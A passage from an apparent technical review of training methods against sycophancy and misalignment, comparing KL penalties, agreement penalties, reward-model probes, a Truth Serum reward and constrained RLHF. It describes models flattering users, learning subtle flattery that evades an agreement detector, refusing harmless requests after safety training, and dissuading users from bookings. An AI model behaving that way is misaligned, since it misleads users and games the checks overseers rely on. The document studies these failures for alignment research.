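Kaczér and colleagues also tested a KL penalty on the fine-tuning data itself, which is the closest supervised counterpart to a global penalty. The table compares this penalty, at a β of 0.1, with ordinary fine-tuning and with mixing in 5 per cent of harmless data from the existing dataset. "General" is the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions. "Trained" is the percentage of misaligned answers in the domain of the training data. The researchers wanted "Trained" to stay high, as a sign that the model could still learn from its training data.

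| Harmful data | General: no protection | General: KL | General: mixing | Trained: no protection | Trained: KL | Trained: mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 51.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.2 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.0 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 17.2 |

This is good evidence for an untargeted penalty, which removed at least 90 per cent of the general misalignment without being computed on any general questions. The penalty also did better than the two-number model predicts. In the medical case, it roughly halved the general shift in log-odds from the untrained model but reduced the trained shift by only about a tenth. Soligo and Turner's work may explain why. Their generally misaligned models had about twice the KL of the narrow ones even on medical questions, so a penalty on medical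 data alone would already favour the narrow solution.

The penalty slowed learning and removed between 31 and 62 per cent of the trained behaviour, while mixing preserved nearly all of it. The penalty also prevented the model from learning to solve algebra problems in which the operators had swapped meanings. The model solved 30 to 38 per cent of these after ordinary fine-tuning, but at most 1 per cent after fine-tuning with the penalty. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a more realistic task that was also unfamiliar to the model.

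*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found a similar drawback in models trained on another model's outputs. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.5 to 5 reduced misaligned answers from 26 to 4 per cent, but increased the loss of task accuracy from 0.7 to 12.3 points. Penalising movement along one internal direction linked to the trait left 6 per cent of answers misaligned, with no loss of accuracy. The 4 and 6 per cent rates are uncertain by several points, so the difference in accuracy is the firmer result.

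### Evidence from reinforcement learning

No published reinforcement learning experiment seems to have compared a global and a targeted penalty at the same total KL. Kaczér and colleagues ran a small test of a global penalty, training a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics with GRPO. Accuracy rose from 66 to 91 per cent without a KL penalty, but only to 88 per cent with a coefficient of 0.1 and 78 per cent with 0.3. With a coefficient of 1, it fell to 61 per cent, lower than before training. They measured only learning, so the results don't show what the penalty protected.

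The closest evidence on targeting comes from *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They trained models to refuse harmful requests while trying to avoid refusals of harmless ones. They applied a KL penalty with a coefficient of 1 to all prompts and added a further penalty of the same strength on harmless prompts only. They also changed the reward on harmless prompts to account for usefulness and honesty as well as safety. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B refused harmless requests with and without the added penalty and the changed reward. Before training, it refused 0.4 per cent of them.

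| Reward on harmless prompts | No extra KL penalty | Extra KL penalty on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 14.4% | 7.8% |
| Safety, usefulness and honesty | 6.6% | 1.2% |

The global penalty alone did not prevent unnecessary refusals, even at a coefficient far above those typical of RLHF. The safety-only reward may itself have favoured them, since a refusal is usually safe. The broader reward should score a refusal below a useful answer, so the 6.6 per cent that remained under it looks more like refusal behaviour that spread from harmful prompts through shared weights. The extra penalty removed most of these refusals, and average accuracy on reasoning tests rose slightly, from 79.9 to 80.6 per cent.

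The extra penalty also doubled the total coefficient on harmless prompts, so some of the benefit could come from a stronger penalty rather than from targeting those prompts. A run with a coefficient of 2 on every prompt would help to settle this. The ablation also needs repeating because its reported figures are inconsistent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues average four error rates, including unnecessary refusal, into a single safety score. For the run with a refusal rate of 14.4 per cent, that average should be at least 3.6, but they report 2.36.

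Other recent methods choose where or when to apply the penalty, but they don't settle the comparison. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) also keeps a model close to its reference on harmless prompts during safety training. For supervised fine-tuning, *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) restricts the penalty to safety-related tokens, and *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) raises the penalty coefficient when a separate critic predicts harmful behaviour.

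When the reward favours flattery, a targeted penalty works like any other KL penalty with a larger β. In the worked example, raising β from 0.05 to 0.5 only on prompts where the user is mistaken would cut flattery from 45 to 12 per cent and leave the penalty for drift unchanged on all other prompts. But the larger penalty would also discourage every other kind of change on the chosen prompts, including clearer explanations and more accurate corrections. To reduce flattery while improving the rest of the answer, a developer would need to penalise flattery directly.

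## Subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward

A developer can penalise sycophancy directly by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of every answer that endorses a user's false belief. The KL coefficient and the reference policy stay the same. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. They have not tested this penalty in training, but related methods have reduced sycophancy in experiments. The main difficulty is that the method needs a detector for agreement, and the model can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

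### The smallest sufficient penalty

Shapira and colleagues require the trained policy to agree with a false belief no more often than the reference policy does. Many policies meet this condition, including the reference policy itself, so the researchers choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary training aims for. Korbak and colleagues' result implies that this policy also has the highest reward, net of the KL penalty, of all the policies that meet the condition.

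Subtracting λ from the reward of agreeing answers divides their weights exp(r/β) by exp(λ/β). With m1 and m0 again standing for the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, this gives

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(m1/m0) − λ/β

The last two terms cancel when λ is β × ln(m1/m0). If m1 is smaller than m0, ordinary training already reduces agreement and needs no correction, so

λ = max( 0, β × ln(m1/m0) )

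When the rest of the reward is independent of flattery, ln(m1/m0) is δ/β, so λ equals δ. In the business-plan example, a margin of 0.1 therefore requires a penalty of 0.1 at any β. With β at 0.05, this penalty lowers flattery from 45 per cent to its original 10 per cent. It reduces the probability of every flattering answer by one factor and raises that of every candid answer by another, so the policy keeps the full improvement in the unrelated score s. A larger β would reduce that improvement. The corrected policy is only 0.29 nats from the uncorrected one.

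The penalty is harder to set when the two kinds of answer have different spreads of scores. In the earlier case, where the averages were equal but flattering answers had a 10 per cent larger standard deviation, λ would have to be 0.47σ, and halving β would double λ. A developer would therefore have to estimate m1 and m0 from sampled answers, and these estimates are unreliable when β is small.

This correction stops sycophancy from rising but does not remove the sycophancy already in the reference policy. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 instead of 0.1 would cut flattery to 1.5 per cent.

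### Separate penalties or a shared one

Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation in a large training run, and the penalties might not suit new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single λ for all prompts that contain a false belief. It keeps the average rate of agreement across these prompts from rising, but the rate on individual prompts can still rise.

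In the earlier example, the base rate is 10 per cent, and the reward favours agreement on 35 per cent of prompts and correction on the rest. With margins of 0.1 and β at 0.05, a shared penalty of about 0.039 keeps the average agreement rate at 10 per cent.

| Agreement after training | No penalty | Shared penalty | Separate penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts where the reward favours agreement | 45% | 27% | 10% |
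| Prompts where it favours correction | 1.5% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Average | 16.7% | 10% | 4.5% |

With the shared penalty, agreement still nearly triples on the first group of prompts, but the overall rate doesn't show this because agreement falls on the others. A shared penalty of 0.1 would keep agreement at or below 10 per cent on every prompt. It would overcorrect on most of them, but this would do little harm if the beliefs really are false, because agreement with a false belief is worth little.

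Shapira and colleagues describe this part of their work as theoretical. They think a reliable detector makes it fairly easy to reduce sycophancy, and that the more important question is whether the other benefits of training survive. They answer that question for the ideal policy with a proof and leave the experiment to future work.

### A probe inside the reward model

Shapira and colleagues cite *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) as evidence that a shared penalty can work. Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe, a single-layer classifier that reads a reward model's internal activations, on about 400 sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. The probe classified 94 per cent of test examples correctly. They then subtracted λ times the probe's score from the reward, choosing λ so that the subtracted term varied three-quarters as much as the reward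 did.

They tested the new reward with best-of-N sampling. The language model OpenChat-3.5 wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and they kept the comment with the highest reward. GPT-4 judged whether that comment was more positive than one written without knowing the user's opinion. They measured sycophancy as the difference between how often the comment was more positive for liked poems and how often it was for disliked ones.

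With UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained partly on human preferences, the gap widened as N increased, but it narrowed when the probe's score was subtracted. The smaller Starling-RM, trained only on synthetic preferences, reduced sycophancy without a penalty, and the penalty reduced it further.

This is good evidence that a reward model's activations contain a usable signal of sycophancy. It is weaker evidence for the minimal correction, since Papadatos and Freedman did not calculate λ from m1 and m0 or limit the penalty to false beliefs. They had also trained the probe on comments about other poems. Best-of-N only selects among a fixed model's answers, so the model had no chance to learn how to evade the probe. Papadatos and Freedman did not measure whether the selected comments became less useful, and they left the trade-off between control and performance to later research.

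### An agreement penalty during training

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) added an agreement penalty to GRPO. Each training prompt gave evidence for or against an opinion, which the user then asserted with varying claims of authority. Four reward terms favoured accurate answers that followed the evidence and resisted the pressure. A fifth penalised answers that hedged or implied the user's opinion. A word-based check detected hedging, and a separate model estimated whether the answer implied the opinion.

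The researchers tested the fifth term by removing it and training Llama 3.1 8B again with everything else unchanged, including a KL coefficient of 0.2. The score for hedging and agreement was 0 with the term and 0.287 without it, while the other three measures hardly changed. Before training, the model had scored 0 on factual questions and 0.07 on matters of opinion. The global KL penalty and the other four reward terms therefore did not prevent this behaviour from increasing.

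The result needs to be replicated because the score combines hedging with agreement and relies on the same kind of detector as the reward. The paper also lists identical results for the trained Llama 3.1 on factual and opinion questions, which suggests a reporting error.

On SycophancyEval, which uses different kinds of pressure, all five models became less sycophantic when the user suggested a wrong answer. Their rates fell by about 16 points, with Llama 3.1 going from 71.5 to 55 per cent. The models already rarely gave in when the user asked "Are you sure?", and that rate fell by 0 to 4 points. On ELEPHANT, the models validated users less, but they were no better at questioning a user's framing or avoiding moral sycophancy. Mohsin and colleagues explain that these require a model to challenge a premise, which the models were not trained to do. A penalty for one form of sycophancy may therefore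 leave others unchanged.

### Agreement that the detector misses

A detector of agreement is only a proxy for the behaviour that the developer wants to reduce. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that an evaluator's error can be rare in the original model's answers and become common once training selects for it. A detector of agreement could make many such errors. Shapira and colleagues note that a model can endorse a view by selective framing, which is hard to tell from neutrality.

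Suppose a tenth of the flattering answers about the business plan are subtle. They praise the plan's real strengths but don't mention its arithmetic error, and the detector misses all of them. With β at 0.05 and a penalty of 0.1, open flattery falls from 9 to 8.5 per cent of all answers, but subtle flattery rises from 1 to 6.9 per cent. The detector picks up only the small fall in open flattery, although total flattery has risen from 10 to 15 per cent.

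Increasing the agreement penalty would nearly eliminate open flattery but leave subtle flattery at up to 7.6 per cent. The KL coefficient, β, has more effect on subtle flattery. With the agreement penalty still at 0.1, subtle flattery would reach 60 per cent with β at 0.02 but only 1.2 per cent with β at 0.5. The KL penalty is therefore still needed alongside an agreement penalty, because a larger β also limits how far training can exploit the detector. Developers could also have people read some of the answers the detector passes, and retrain it on the flattery they find.

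### Punishing agreement with users who are right

The opposite error is to penalise agreement when the user is right. The minimal correction avoids this in theory because it applies only to false beliefs, but in practice someone or something must decide which beliefs are false.

Papadatos and Freedman first trained a probe only on questions of opinion. It gave any agreement a positive sycophancy score, so it would have penalised a model for agreeing that the earth is round. They then added questions about whether film reviews were positive or negative, and labelled an answer sycophantic only if both the user and the assistant were wrong.

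Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader has separate labels for contested claims, religious or moral values, and unverifiable personal experiences. It places each answer in one of seven categories, from strong challenge to explicit validation. One category is for leaving out a relevant concern, so the grader could in principle catch the subtle flattery in the example above. It agreed with expert judgements on 92.9 per cent of 99 held-out items. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used it for measurement, and a policy trained against it might learn to produce answers that it classifies much less accurately.

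Mistakenly penalising agreement with a valid claim can have a large effect. Suppose the user is right, the reference policy agrees 90 per cent of the time, and the reward is otherwise the same whether or not the model agrees. With β at 0.05, a mistaken penalty of 0.1 would reduce agreement to 55 per cent. If the reward before the penalty is 0.1 higher for agreement on such prompts, the penalty cancels that difference and agreement stays at 90 per cent.

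The experiment by Mohsin and colleagues is somewhat reassuring. Their penalty applied even when the evidence supported the user, so it discouraged warranted agreement too. Yet in those cases, Llama 3.1 kept to the position it took without pressure in 97.9 per cent of its factual answers before training and 98.4 per cent after. The other reward terms probably offset the penalty.

There is little evidence on whether penalising agreement makes a model less helpful overall. Mohsin and colleagues' main results do not include a general test of helpfulness. Penalties on other behaviours have sometimes made results worse, as Singhal and colleagues' length penalty did on two of their three datasets.

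### A reward that needs no agreement detector

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, avoided the detector by using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for eliciting honest answers when nobody can check them. The model answers the same true-or-false question several times after the user has stated a view. With each answer, it predicts how the whole group of answers will divide. The reward for one answer is

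ln( share of the group giving that answer / share the group predicted ) − KL( actual shares ‖ this answer's prediction )

The predicted share is a geometric mean of the group's predictions. If 60 per cent of the answers are "false" and every prediction was 50 per cent, the first term gives each "false" answer 0.18 and each "true" answer −0.22. An answer that the whole group gives and fully expects gets nothing from that term, so agreeing with the user brings no bonus in itself. The researchers prove that in very large groups a sycophantic answer has a lower expected reward than an honest one. The proof treats the sampled answers as coming from rational respondents who each hold some private evidence.

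Training with this reward in GRPO cut the rate at which the model changed its answer under pressure from 23 to 4 per cent, and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80 to 93 per cent. The results matched those of GRPO with a reward for correct answers, although the Truth Serum reward used no answer key. They were also comparable to those of two supervised methods that do use correct answers, but training with the Truth Serum reward needed much more computation.

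The theory does not fully explain why the method works. When Mytsyk and colleagues removed the prediction term, sycophancy no longer fell. Two variants of the Truth Serum designed for small groups also failed to reduce it, but another method that uses no predictions did reduce it. The two successful methods give rarer answers a higher reward, and the researchers conjecture that this matters most, although they compared only four methods on one dataset.

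The reward also depends on what the model believes. If the model shares the user's misconception, an honest answer repeats it. The formula needs a fixed set of possible answers, so it does not apply directly to open-ended advice or comments on a business plan. Because the Truth Serum score was the whole reward, the experiment does not show whether that score would outweigh a preference for agreement in a reward model trained on human ratings.

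### A limit and multiplier for each behaviour

Constrained RLHF still needs a detector, but it adjusts the size of the penalty during training. The developer sets a limit on how often a behaviour may occur, and after each batch the algorithm updates the penalty, for example by

new λ = max( 0, old λ + step size × (measured rate − limit) )

The penalty, known as a Lagrange multiplier, grows while the behaviour is above its limit and shrinks while it is below. Ziegler and colleagues' controller for the KL coefficient worked similarly but responded to total drift. *Safe RLHF* (2023) applies the idea to harm. One model scores helpfulness, another scores harmfulness, and training maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm under a limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives a general form with a separate multiplier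 for each limited objective and one KL penalty for the whole policy.

If the limit on agreement is the reference policy's own rate, the multiplier should ideally settle at the shared penalty that Shapira and colleagues derive. It can also help in a case their formula leaves out, where the reward neither favours nor penalises agreement but sycophancy spreads through shared weights. In that case m1 equals m0, so the formula gives a penalty of zero, but a multiplier that depends on the measured rate of agreement would still rise, provided that training includes prompts with false beliefs.

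*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested separate multipliers on a dialogue task with GPT-2, using one reward for word overlap with a reference reply and another for matching its intent. Increasing each reward improved quality up to a point and then made it worse. The researchers set each reward's target near that point and trained the policy to stay as close as possible to the original model while reaching both targets. This method gave better results than ordinary PPO with fixed weights and held up better when training lasted three times as long.

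The targets had to be accurate, since setting them 10 per cent too high or too low reduced quality. Finding them also required some access to the true measure of quality, which the researchers represented with an average of other automatic metrics. Another version, which maximised both rewards but capped each one, did less well, probably because its training was less stable. The experiment suggests that a developer could cap a reward for user approval before it does harm, although it did not involve sycophancy.

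Like a shared penalty, an average limit can still allow a model to constantly flatter a small group of users. A developer who can identify those users could set a separate limit for them.

A constraint also does not guarantee that the final model will stay within the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that the mathematical guarantees hold only on average, and that averaging the parameters of large models from different stages of training is not practical. The paper proposes a fixed penalty that applies only while expected harm is above the limit, which bounds the size of any violation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely a trained model is to meet its limit.

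### Behaviours that nobody listed

Developers have to name a behaviour before they can penalise or limit it. The Truth Serum reward doesn't need a detector, but someone still has to write prompts in which users push a view. A global KL penalty doesn't require developers to name behaviours in advance, because it discourages every change from the reference policy on the training prompts, including changes nobody anticipated.

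Blocking a named behaviour can also make a model more likely to adopt another. When Williams and colleagues filtered out false claims about bookings, their model talked users out of booking instead, and a penalty for agreement would not have caught that. Mohsin and colleagues foresaw that a vague, agreeable answer could score moderately well on the other terms, so they included hedging in their penalty.
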